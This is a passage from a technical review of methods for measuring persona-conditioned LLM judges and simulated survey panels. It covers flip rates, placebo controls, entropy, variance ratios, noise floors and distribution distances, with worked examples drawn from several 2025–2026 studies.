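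*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same method for personas that rate statements from 0 to 5, taking the probabilities of the six digits. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested the method on one open model, OLMo-7B, by asking it each survey question 100 times and comparing the answers with the token probabilities. The average distance between the two distributions was 0.034, where 0 means identical.

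The match is sometimes worse. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models that were given descriptions of voters to play, with 32 million answers in total. A model may begin with "My answer is" instead of a letter, so its first token can be a poor guide to its eventual answer. The methods based on token probabilities also produced more invalid answers, especially with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

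Ahnert and colleagues then changed the format and order of the answer options. For the largest models, answers read from the first token agreed across these versions with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27, compared with 0.74 when the model had to choose from a list of valid answers. A judge whose answers are read from the first token could therefore appear to respond to its persona when it is responding to the layout of the prompt.

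Token probabilities are harder to use when judges write a rationale first, as those in *P-GenRM* do. Reading the first token skips the rationale and so measures a different judge. The probability after the rationale depends on that particular rationale, and another call might produce one that favors the other reply. The researcher then has to average over many rationales, which again requires repeated calls.

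Anyone running an open model can read its probabilities, but those of commercial models are often unavailable. *MORABLES* (2025) notes that GPT-4o returned the 20 most likely tokens, which nearly always included the answer letters, while Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned none. Newer models often don't return probabilities either. A developer's post in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* shows OpenAI's API refusing a request for them because the model is a reasoning model, although GPT-5.1 did return some. Anthropic lists the setting that requests probabilities as ignored in its OpenAI-compatible API. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although 2.5 Flash had returned them.

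### Uninformative prompts

Even exact probabilities do not establish that the judge responded to the person described, because adding a profile changes the prompt's wording and length, which alone can change the label. A persona study therefore needs controls that should not affect the label, such as a reworded default prompt and a profile irrelevant to the item. The persona should flip more labels than these controls do, and more than change between identical calls.

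Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much rewording a judge prompt changes the labels a model gives. They wrote four paraphrases of each prompt for grading dialogue, answers and summaries, and had people confirm that the task stayed the same. Five models then judged the same material under all five wordings at a temperature close to 0. The models gave yes/no verdicts or ratings rather than choosing between two replies.

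| What changed between runs | Judge | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, temperature near 0 | Models | 0.89 |
| Wording of the instructions, temperature near 0 | Models | 0.40 |
| Wording of the instructions | Ten human annotators | 0.80 |
| Nothing, temperature 0.7 | Models | 0.39 |

The average in the main results is 0.40, though a passage in the text gives 0.24. By either figure, rewording affected the models far more than people. At a temperature of 0.7, however, repeating an identical prompt produced as little agreement as rewording did at a temperature near 0. A persona study therefore has to run its controls at the same temperature as its personas.

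The effect of rewording also varies with the task. Kimi-K2.5's kappa across wordings was 0.90 when it rated whether answers followed from the evidence, but 0.15 when it judged whether a reply was understandable. For yes/no labels, which are closest to a choice between two replies, the verdict under the original wording matched the most common of the five verdicts in 94.7% of cases, although kappa was about 0.21. High agreement and a low kappa can occur together when one answer is much more common than the other. The safest approach is therefore to reword the actual preference prompt and report raw flips.

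An irrelevant profile tests whether any description of a person shifts the model, which a paraphrase cannot test. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives an example in which changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk also changed the colour of phone case the user chose. If changing one trait can change unrelated choices, a flipped label is weak evidence that the judge understood a person's tastes.

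*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested simulated financial agents by inserting either a reminder of the agent's persona or, as a placebo, a standard legal notice about past performance. The notice barely changed behaviour for any of the three personas. The reminder had effects about ten times larger, but their direction varied by persona, so they cancelled out when pooled and the overall test found no effect. Because averaging over personas can hide real effects in this way, the excess over the placebo should be calculated for each persona before averaging.

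### Moving away from the default is not moving toward people

A persona may pass all these controls and still make the judge worse at predicting people's judgments. Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, using relevance judgments, which grade how well a document answers a search query. These are grades rather than preferences, but the study has a standard baseline judge and human labels for the same documents.

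Six models graded documents for 54 short factual queries (the DL20 collection) and 86 longer, more open ones (RAG24). The baseline was UMBRELA, an existing prompt for relevance grading. Eight persona versions each added one sentence telling the model whom to act as. Two used fixed roles, an evidence checker and a professional search rater. The other six used profiles from two libraries, each of which supplied a person close to the query, an expert in the query's field, and an "orthogonal" person chosen to be far from the query. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents of state testing, one orthogonal persona was a nightclub interior designer.

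Mohtadi and colleagues compared grades with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a two-grade disagreement four times as heavily as a one-grade disagreement. The larger models' grades mostly stayed close to the baseline, although GPT-4o's moved away from it on RAG24. The two smallest models' grades moved much more, and the orthogonal personas tended to cause the largest shifts.

For the comparison with people, a persona "won" a query if its weighted kappa with the human labels was higher than the baseline's. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the eight personas, with the average change in kappa in brackets.

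| Model | Queries won, DL20 | Queries won, RAG24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20–37% (−0.080 to −0.043) | 13–26% (−0.116 to −0.072) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48–61% (−0.012 to +0.013) | 47–62% (−0.007 to +0.005) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33–70% (−0.051 to +0.037) | 40–57% (−0.015 to +0.008) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–9% (−0.163 to −0.102) | 21–30% (−0.079 to −0.047) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30–74% (−0.024 to +0.039) | 43–58% (−0.014 to 0.000) |
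| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32–63% (−0.193 to +0.023) | 13–48% (−0.173 to −0.008) |

Of the 96 combinations of model, persona and collection, only 26 raised average agreement with people. The largest gain was 0.039 and the largest loss 0.193. Llama 3.1 8B would have had a high flip rate, but nearly all of its changes moved it away from the human labels. A persona that changes nothing on a query cannot win it, so a win rate below 50% may come from repeating the unconditioned model's choices. The average change in kappa is therefore the better guide.

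The best result, 74% of DL20 queries for Qwen 2.5 72B, came from an orthogonal persona, a profile chosen to be unlike the query. The persona may have made the model stricter or more lenient in general, since it is very unlikely to have supplied a relevant point of view. The judges ran at temperature 0 and the study reports no repeated baseline run, so changes of about 0.01 could also be noise.

Other studies find that personas can move models' answers either toward or away from people's. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), personas brought Qwen and OLMo closer to the rates at which people gave each response, but moved GPT, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek further away. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), eight models judged a contract dispute, and personas moved their average answers toward those of ordinary people, by about a third of a scale point on whether a consumer had consented to the fees.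 The statistical evidence was borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

### Copying the default, or leaving it together

A high excess flip rate rules out a panel that copies the unconditioned model, but the personas may still be alike. Suppose the unconditioned model picks A with probability 0.9. Ten personas that each pick A with probability 0.9 flip 18% of labels, and ten that each pick it with probability 0.1 flip 82%, but the personas within each panel agree with each other 82% of the time.

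Different personas can shift a model's answers in the same direction. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gave a model eight character types and found that all eight scored higher than the base model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. If a control with an irrelevant profile produces the same shift, the cause is probably the presence of a persona rather than anything in its description.

With q̄_i as the average of q_ij over the panel, the distance from the default splits into two parts:

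average of (q_ij − q_i0)² = (q̄_i − q_i0)² + average of (q_ij − q̄_i)².

The first part is the shift that all personas share, and the second is the between-persona variance, which takes care to estimate from noisy calls. The next table applies this to the example panels, assuming the unconditioned model picks A with probability 0.95 on every item. The values for the fixed-choice panel are averages over its coin tosses.

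| Panel | Flip rate | Excess flip rate | Squared distance from default | Part shared by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-following | 0.095 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fixed-choice | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Two-camp | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The excess flip rate separates the default-following panel from the other three, which all have the same score. The coin-flip judges all move from 0.95 to 0.5, so their entire distance from the default is a shared shift. In the fixed-choice and two-camp panels, about half or more of the distance comes from differences between the judges.

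## How widely the labels on one item are spread

A researcher can also look only at the tally of labels on each item, ignoring which judge chose which label. Let p_i be the share of the panel's labels on item i that are A. Three summaries of this share are common.

The label variance is V_i = p_i(1 − p_i). It is 0 when the panel is unanimous and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split.

The label entropy is

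H_i = −p_i log₂ p_i − (1 − p_i) log₂(1 − p_i).

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the label a randomly picked judge gave from the tally alone. A unanimous item has 0 bits of entropy, and an evenly split item has 1 bit.

The inverse Simpson index, 1 / [p_i² + (1 − p_i)²], gives the effective number of options in use. With more than two options, the denominator is the sum of the squared shares of all the options. If four options receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the labels, the index is 1.9, although judges used all four. A plain count of options, like the one in *What Would GPT Click*, gives an option chosen once the same weight as the favourite. The count also grows with the number of judges. Ten default-following judges use 1.4 options per item on average, and a thousand would use both options on every item.

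The first four columns of figures below show what a very large panel of each kind would give. The last column shows the average entropy from ten judges who each label the item once.

| Panel | Share choosing A | Variance | Inverse Simpson | Entropy (bits) | Entropy from ten single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-following | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
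| Fixed-choice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Two-camp | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three measures distinguish the default-following panel from the other three panels. When the panels are large, though, none of the measures distinguishes those three from one another, so even the coin-flip panel gets the highest possible score. Splitting the entropy into a part due to personas and a part due to noise requires repeated calls.

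### The same information as raw agreement

For two-way labels, the variance on an item determines how often pairs of judges agree on it. Suppose n_i = J·p_i of the J judges pick A. A pair disagrees when one member comes from these n_i judges and the other from the remaining J − n_i, so there are n_i(J − n_i) disagreeing pairs out of J(J − 1)/2. The share of pairs that agree is therefore

P_i = 1 − 2n_i(J − n_i) / [J(J − 1)] = 1 − 2·[J / (J − 1)]·p_i(1 − p_i).

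In the two-camp panel, p_i = 0.5 and J = 10, so P_i = 1 − 2 × (10/9) × 0.25 = 0.444, which matches the result of counting the pairs. Averaging both sides over the items gives the same relation between mean raw agreement and mean variance. With ten judges, 90% agreement is therefore equivalent to a mean variance of 0.045, and a paper that reports both has not confirmed its result by a second method.

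Entropy and the inverse Simpson index also depend only on p_i, so all of these measures rank individual items in the same order. Their averages over items can rank two panels differently. Suppose one panel of ten splits nine to one on every item, while another splits evenly on 40% of items and is unanimous on the rest. The first has the higher mean entropy (0.47 bits against 0.40), but the second has the higher mean variance (0.10 against 0.09). Relative to an even split, entropy gives a lone dissenter more weight than variance does, so a researcher comparing panels should choose the measure before seeing the results.

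The measures differ more with ratings because entropy ignores the distance between options. If half the judges rate a reply 1 and half rate it 5, the entropy is 1 bit and the variance is 4. If half rate it 3 and half rate it 4, the entropy is still 1 bit, but the variance is 0.25. The agreement identity also has a version for ratings, in which J/(J − 1) times the variance equals half the average squared difference between pairs of judges.

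### Small panels look too uniform

Entropy from a few judges is too low on average. If a large pool of judges divides evenly on an item, ten of them will usually split six to four or seven to three by luck, and any uneven split has an entropy below 1 bit. The average over all possible draws of ten is 0.92 bits, a shortfall of about 0.08. The Miller–Madow correction adds an approximation of this shortfall:

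H_corrected = H + (m − 1) / (2J ln 2),

where m is the number of options that received at least one label. With ten judges and both options in use, it adds 0.072 bits. This brings the coin-flip panel's average to within 0.005 bits of the true value.

The correction works less well on lopsided items. Ten default-following judges are unanimous on about 60% of items, where m = 1 and the correction adds nothing. It raises their average entropy only from 0.21 to 0.24 bits, still below the true value of 0.29. On a single item that splits five to five, the corrected entropy is 1.07 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two options. The correction is therefore useful only for averages over many items, and only when the ten judges are a sample from a larger pool. A researcher interested in just these ten judges can use their actual split without correction.

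Variance is easier to correct, because multiplying it by J/(J − 1) removes the bias exactly, whatever the true share. The agreement identity already includes this factor, so raw pairwise agreement has no small-panel bias.

The bias matters most when a large simulated panel is compared with a few human raters. Six raters from an evenly divided population have an average entropy of 0.86 bits. A panel of a thousand judges that splits 71 to 29 has about the same entropy, so it would seem to match the public even though it leans much further to one side. One remedy is to draw six judges from the panel at random, compute the entropy of their labels, and average the entropy over many draws.

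*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) applies this procedure, which ecologists call rarefaction, to written opinions instead of labels. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions taken from real user queries, with and without personas, and another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer. The models expressed an average of 338 opinions per question with no persona and 204 when they played people with long biographies. Because a larger sample tends to contain more kinds of opinion, Yao drew equal numbers of opinions from each condition and averaged the results over 30 draws. In these equal samples, the long biographies gave 13 to 61% more categories of opinion than no persona, and the gain was statistically significant for six of the seven models.

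### Pooling items before measuring

A researcher has to compute the share p_i separately for each item. Suppose a panel unanimously picks A on ten items and B on ten others. The entropy of every item is 0, but if the researcher pools all the labels, half of them are A and the pooled entropy is 1 bit.

The default-following panel shows the same effect when the names of the replies are swapped on half the items. The pooled entropy is 1 bit, while the average per-item entropy is still 0.29 bits. The difference of 0.71 bits reflects how much easier it is to predict a label when we know which item it belongs to. Per-item entropy has an advantage over kappa here because swapping the names on an item changes p_i to 1 − p_i, which leaves all three measures unchanged.

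### Simulated spread divided by human spread

The variance ratio compares the panel's spread with that of people on the same items:

R = mean of V_i over the simulated panel / mean of V_i over the human raters,

with the small-panel correction on both sides. If people split evenly, the default-following panel has R = 0.19 and the other three have R = 1. If 95 to 5 were also the human split, the default-following panel would have R = 1. Averaging before dividing matters, because three raters from an evenly divided population are unanimous on a quarter of items, and the ratio for those items has a zero denominator. Some studies report the ratio of standard deviations instead, which is the square root of R, so a value of 0.5 there means a quarter of the human variance.

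Reports of too little variance began with early simulations of survey respondents. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, found that GPT-3.5 answered some questions about politics and morals almost identically on every run. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT demographic profiles, and its answers still varied less than those of real respondents.

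Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether much richer profiles would help. They invited back members of an American panel who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. Of them, 1,784 took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1 then acted as a "digital twin" of each person, answering the same questions with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

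The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140. Most outcomes were ratings, so the result concerns survey answers rather than choices between two replies. The twins ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some random variation between calls to their spread, so the differences between personas were probably even smaller. On 82 outcomes, participants saw different versions of the question, so part of the spread on both sides comes from wording, which is a mild case of the pooling problem.

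Peng and colleagues also ran the model with an empty profile. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from the empty-profile answers and by 0.252 from the real people's answers. They conclude that the twins stay too close to the base model, and that a good twin's answers would be closer to the person's than to the empty profile's.

That standard is too strict for a twin that gives its best guess. If a forecaster answers with the average for people with a given profile, the standard deviation of its answers, divided by that of real answers, equals the correlation between the two. When profiles predict answers weakly, the guesses therefore vary little and lie closer to the overall average than to most people's answers. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction model on the same profiles and up to 650 people's real answers to each question, and its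 predictions for new people correlated with their answers at less than 0.29. If these profiles can't support much better predictions, even an ideal best-guess twin would have less than a third of the human standard deviation.

The twins' correlation with their human counterparts, however, averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given just demographics. Their mean answers were also off by 0.35 human standard deviations on average, so some of the missing spread probably reflects a pull toward the model's own default. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not perform significantly better than GPT-4.1.

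A preference judge that always picks the majority's favourite has no variance in its labels on an item, yet it matches people more often than a judge whose choices vary as theirs do. It is better for predicting one user's choice but worse for producing a dataset with a realistic share of A votes. A low variance ratio is therefore a more serious fault in synthetic preference data than in a tool that predicts individual choices.

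### Wrong average or wrong spread?

A panel of ratings can differ from human ratings because its average is wrong, because its spread is wrong, or both. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, measure the two errors separately:

mean mismatch = |μ_model − μ_human|

dispersion mismatch = |σ_model − σ_human|,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the answers. They ran 11 models through nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or what reserve price to set in an auction. The human data came from a project that had repeated each experiment at more than one site. The simulated participants received a role and the original instructions, but no individual profiles.

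The overall error in this study is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which simulated answers would have to move to reproduce the human ones. For LLaMA-70B, a large open model, dispersion mismatch made up more than 70% of that distance in four of the nine experiments. Errors in the mean dominated in two, and the other three were mixed. In one of the four, participants ordered stock of a high-profit product, and their orders varied widely, while those simulated by even the strongest models clustered on a few quantities. The 70% is only a rough guide, because the distance also depends on the shapes of the distributions and so does not divide exactly into mean and dispersion errors.

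Zhang and colleagues also asked LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning before answering. In one inventory experiment, this moved the average order closer to the human data, from 9.2 to 10.0 units under one payment scheme and from 7.9 to 9.5 under another. But across the nine experiments, explanations did little to improve the spread of its answers. When its written reasoning used uncertainty to justify repeating the same action, its answers tended to be more concentrated than people's. Although these experiments tested business decisions, they give a reason to check the spread of labels from preference judges that write a rationale before choosing.

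When there are only two options, errors in the mean and errors in the variance are no longer distinct. This applies to one of the experiments with errors mainly in the mean, which asked participants whether to buy a product. If the answers are 0 and 1, the share p_i fixes both the mean and the variance, and the Wasserstein distance is |p_i − h_i|. A panel with the right share of A votes must also have the right variance, but a panel with the right variance can still have the wrong share. If 70% of people prefer A and only 30% of the panel does, both variances are 0.21 and the ratio is 1, although the panel favours the reply that most people rejected. Studies of preference labels therefore have to report the shares alongside the variance ratio.

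### Raising the temperature

A panel's labels can spread more widely without its personas having more influence. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen-32B at temperatures from 0.5 to 4, with several sampling settings at each. In the single-bidder auction, the smallest distance from the human reserve prices across those settings fell from 7.7 at temperature 0.5 to 3.2 at temperature 4. The simulated sellers had no profiles, so the extra variety came from sampling noise and from chance events in each seller's earlier rounds.

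Matching human spread this way has other drawbacks. Above a temperature of 1.5, the share of runs that produced usable numbers often dropped sharply, and the comparison left out the failed runs. The best settings also differed between experiments. The researchers found them by comparing the output with the same human data they used to score it, so a researcher without human answers would not know which temperature to choose.

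For a judge that answers with one token, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds of a choice, log[q / (1 − q)]. A default-following judge that picks the favourite 95% of the time would pick it 81% of the time at twice the temperature and 68% at four times. The panel's entropy would rise from 0.29 to 0.69 and then 0.91 bits, close to the value for the coin-flip panel, even though every judge would still have the same taste.

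Temperature may have less effect on the variety of written opinions. Yao found that raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect, while adding one sentence about the speaker's occupation had a large one. Adding age, race, gender and location to that sentence did not consistently increase variety, and reduced it on three of the seven models. The temperature result does not conflict with the business experiments, which changed temperature by much more.

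### Whether the panel disagrees where people do

A panel can have the right amount of disagreement overall but show it on the wrong items. For example, if people split evenly on ten items and agree unanimously on ten others, while the panel does the reverse, the two mean variances are equal and R = 1. The mismatch shows up in the correlation across items between the simulated V_i and the human V_i, which is −1 in this example.

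The correlation does not measure the amount of spread, so it cannot replace the variance ratio. A panel with a tenth of the human variance on every item would have a correlation of 1. The correlation is also undefined if human variance is the same on every item, as it is for the example panels.

Small samples pull the correlation toward zero, because each V_i contains sampling error. Suppose people split evenly on half of a long list of items and 95 to 5 on the rest, and a panel picks A with exactly the human probability on each item. With ten judges and six human raters per item, the expected correlation is only about 0.72. An observed 0.6 would then be close to the best possible result, but with hundreds of raters it would be a clear failure.

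A high correlation may also arise without personas. If one reply is plainly wrong, people and judges will both be nearly unanimous, and if two replies are almost equally good, both will split. An unconditioned model called repeatedly would show the same pattern. The researcher should collect as many labels per item from the unconditioned model as from the panel and compute the same correlation. The personas have helped to locate human disagreement only if the panel's correlation is higher.

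## Distance from the label distributions of real raters

A panel can disagree as much as people do and still favour the reply that most people reject. To catch this, researchers compare the panel's labels with the human label distribution, the share of real raters who gave each label. For one item, let p_k be the share of the panel's labels that went to option k, and h_k the share of the human labels.

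The total variation distance adds up the gaps between the two sets of shares and halves the sum:

TV = ½ · Σ_k |p_k − h_k|.

It equals the smallest share of the panel's labels that would have to change for the two sets to match, and it runs from 0 to 1.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory:

KL(h‖p) = Σ_k h_k log₂(h_k / p_k).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(h‖p) is the average number of extra bits per label needed to record people's labels, which have distribution h, with a code designed for the panel's distribution p instead of for h. Swapping h and p usually changes the value.

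The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, m_k = (p_k + h_k)/2:

JS = ½ · KL(p‖m) + ½ · KL(h‖m).

It runs from 0 to 1 bit.

The Wasserstein (or earth mover's) distance, which measures how far labels would have to move along a scale, is for options that have an order, such as ratings. If the K options are one step apart, and P_k and H_k are the shares of labels at option k or below, then

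W = |P_1 − H_1| + |P_2 − H_2| + … + |P_(K−1) − H_(K−1)|.

### A unanimous panel and a divided public

If real raters split evenly between A and B on an item and the panel unanimously picks A, the total variation distance is 0.5, because half of the panel's labels would have to change to match the raters'. The midpoint between the two distributions is 75% A and 25% B. The panel's divergence from it is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits and the raters' is 0.208 bits, so the JS divergence, the average of the two, is 0.31 bits.

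When people split evenly between two labels and the panel is unanimous, KL(panel‖people) is 1 bit, but KL(people‖panel) is infinite because the panel gives no weight to a label that half the people chose. Adding a small count to each of the panel's options avoids the infinite value, but the result then depends on the size of that count. With ten unanimous judges, adding 0.5 to each option gives 1.26 bits, and adding 0.1 gives 2.34 bits.

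| Distance from a 50/50 human split | Unanimous panel | Panel that splits 95/5 | Panel that splits 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| KL(h‖p), bits | Infinite | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| KL(p‖h), bits | 1 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Jensen–Shannon, bits | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.007 |
| Wasserstein | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

Small JS values are easy to misread. The 60/40 panel has one label in ten wrong, but its JS divergence is only 0.007 bits because JS divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. Papers also report it on different scales. With natural logarithms the maximum is 0.69 instead of 1, and some papers report the square root, which would be 0.56 for the unanimous panel.

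With two options, the Wasserstein and total variation distances both equal the gap between the panel's share of A votes and the human share, so the Wasserstein row repeats the total variation row and adds nothing. On a rating scale the two can differ a lot. If every human rates a reply 5, a panel that always gives 4 and a panel that always gives 1 both have a total variation distance of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4. Studies often divide the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale, so that it also runs from 0 to 1.

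Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, object to relying on any one of these measures alone because the choice among them is partly arbitrary and Wasserstein distance makes little sense for options with no natural order. They also point out that nobody can tell whether a middling value such as 0.2 is large or small without a baseline for what a good simulator would score.

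### One item at a time, or all the labels together

As with entropy, pooling all the labels can give a very different result from averaging over items, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If people split evenly on every item, the panel that unanimously picks A on ten items and B on ten others has an average per-item total variation distance of 0.5 and a pooled distance of 0. If each item has the same weight in the panel's labels as in the human labels, the pooled distance can never exceed the per-item average, so pooling never makes the panel look further from people.

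Pooled shares are the right target for some purposes. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often speakers in each period expressed solidarity with migrants and on what grounds. Language models without personas labelled the passages, and people labelled a subset of 2,184. The strongest models came close to human agreement on individual passages, but their pooled shares were biased because they labelled too many passages as "group-based" solidarity (support for people seen as part of the community). In the human labels, compassionate solidarity was the most common kind.

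The study then corrected the pooled shares with a small set of human labels. For passage n, the corrected label is

Ỹ_n = g_n + (R_n / π_n)(Y_n − g_n),

where g_n is a prediction of the human label based on the models' labels, Y_n is the human label, R_n is 1 if people labelled the passage and 0 otherwise, and π_n is the probability that they did. If people labelled one passage in thirty from some decade, each error they uncovered counts thirty times, standing in for similar errors in the passages nobody checked. The average of Ỹ_n then lies much closer to the human average. But the individual labels are no better than before. This method would help someone estimating what share of the public prefers a type of reply, and it would not repair a preference dataset, in which each row has to make sense separately.

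### Why a perfect simulator scores 0.19

Sampling errors in opposite directions can cancel in an agreement rate, but they add up in a distance between distributions because a distance cannot be negative. The noise floor is the distance that finite samples alone would produce if the two underlying distributions were identical.

Suppose the public is evenly divided and a simulator has learned this exactly, so that it gives A a share of 0.5. The researcher checks it against five human raters per item. Five people cannot split evenly. They split three to two on 62.5% of items, which puts the simulator at a distance of 0.1. They split four to one on 31% of items (a distance of 0.3) and agree unanimously on 6% (a distance of 0.5). The average is

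0.625 × 0.1 + 0.3125 × 0.3 + 0.0625 × 0.5 = 0.19.

Adding items does not lower the floor, so a study with ten thousand items and five raters each will still have a floor of 0.19, measured very precisely. Adding raters lowers it slowly, to 0.09 with 20 raters per item and 0.04 with 100. Sampling noise in the panel raises it. If the simulator consists of ten judges who each label the item once, the expected distance from five raters is 0.22.

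Pooling labels across items lowers the distance that even a perfect simulator would have. Twenty items with five raters each give 100 human labels, so its pooled distance would be about 0.04. A paper that reports pooled distances will therefore show smaller numbers than one that reports per-item distances, even for the same panel and the same human raters.

The floor also varies with how much people disagree. With five raters it is 0.19 on an evenly split item but only 0.08 where the population splits 95 to 5, so contentious items will look harder to simulate even for a perfect simulator. Hong and colleagues found that the distance between GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and people's grew with the entropy of the human answers. They attribute this to a failure to represent diverse opinions, which is probably right for an old model that they also tested in other ways. But noise would produce some of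 this increase, and a panel that always gives the same answer would produce a steep one.

With a single rater per item, total variation favours a collapsed panel, as raw agreement with people does. If 70% of people prefer A, a panel that always picks A has an average distance of 0.3, while one that splits 70/30, matching the population, has an average distance of 0.42. Squared distance avoids this fault because its expected value is lowest when the panel's share equals the population's, however many raters there are.

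### Comparing people with other people

The usual remedy is to measure how far people are from one another and use that as the reference. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, did this for simulated answers to two psychological questionnaires. One used six items to measure belief that people generally get what they deserve. The other measured the difference between gut feelings about African-Americans and European-Americans. The human data came from 85 people, each of whom Cummins simulated under 252 configurations. These varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the model was given all the questions at once.

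To get the human reference, Cummins randomly split the 85 people into two halves, computed the Wasserstein distance between the halves, and repeated this 2,000 times. Scores were on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Questionnaire | Distance between two halves of the people | Mean distance, simulated to human | Middle 95% of configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
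| Gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

The average configuration was between two and four times as far from people as people were from each other. Without that human reference, a distance of 0.07 would look excellent and 0.19 tolerable. A few configurations fell within the human range, but a good fit on one questionnaire did not reliably go with a good fit on the other (the correlation across configurations was 0.12 and not statistically significant). These distances are based on each person's total score, so a configuration could match the distribution of totals and still be wrong about the separate questions.

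A split-half reference also makes the simulation look better than it should. Each half contains only about 42 people, while the simulated and human samples each had about 85, and smaller samples are further apart by chance. The distance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the correct floors are nearer 0.035 and 0.02. The reference overstates the floor even more when the researcher knows the simulator's probabilities exactly. With six raters from an evenly divided public, two halves of three are on average 0.31 apart, but a perfect simulator would on average be only 0.16 from all six.

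Cummins also compared how well the configurations and a separate half of the human sample recovered the correlation between the two questionnaires. On average, 45.4% of the configurations beat the human half, but at least one did in 99.7% of the splits. A researcher who tries hundreds of configurations and reports the best will therefore nearly always seem to have matched people. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the configuration using some of the raters and measuring the distance with the others.

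Bootstrapping gives a reference distance without splitting the sample. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) drew 100 samples with replacement from the human answers and averaged the Wasserstein distance between each sample and the original. They treat this average, about 0.1, as the best score a model could be expected to reach. A uniform guess scores 0.2.

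That 0.1 is surprisingly high. Their dataset has 2.9 million answers across 5,998 combinations of experimental condition and question, or about 480 each. Resampling 480 answers on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the distribution by less than 0.025 on average. Either many combinations have far fewer answers or the 0.1 is a rough illustration.

The size of the floor matters because Kolluri and colleagues report improvements as percentages of the raw distance. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on human answers brought its answers 26% closer to people's in studies left out of its training. A fall from 0.20 to 0.15 is a 25% improvement in raw distance, but it removes half of the removable error if the floor is 0.1 and less than a third if the floor is 0.02.

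On small samples the bootstrap underestimates the floor, whereas splitting overestimates it. If five raters happen to agree on an item, every resample is unanimous and the estimated floor for that item is 0. For five raters from an evenly divided public, the bootstrap estimate averages 0.14, but the true floor is 0.19. The bootstrap therefore makes a good simulator look slightly worse than it is.

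The human reference can also be an agreement score. Kostikova and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with the consensus of the others, using macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives every category equal weight. On the older speeches, with ten fine-grained categories, people scored 0.30 and GPT-5 scored 0.34. The model's score would look like a failure without the human score for comparison. But a consensus discards the split among the annotators, so a high score does not show that a model reproduces their disagreement.

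### Subtracting the human distance

*SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah et al., 2025) reports a fidelity gap, which is the distance between a simulation and people minus the distance between people themselves. If a simulation is 0.35 from people and people are 0.06 from each other, the gap is 0.29. The paper's personas are life stories that a language model wrote from the posts of real Bluesky users. Models conditioned on these stories answered questions from two waves of a Pew Research Center survey, one about food and medicine and the other about artificial intelligence and human enhancement. A matching step first selected personas to fit the demographics of the real respondents.

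For each demographic group, the fidelity gap is the distance between the simulated and human answers minus the distance between two random halves of the human group, averaged over 20 splits. Across all respondents, the distance between the human halves was 0.06 in one wave and 0.08 in the other. The simulated populations were 0.35 to 0.43 from the human answers, including the one based on a rival set of life stories that did not use real posts. This leaves a fidelity gap of roughly 0.29 to 0.35, so noise explains little of the mismatch. The differences between the persona sets were much smaller than their distance from people.

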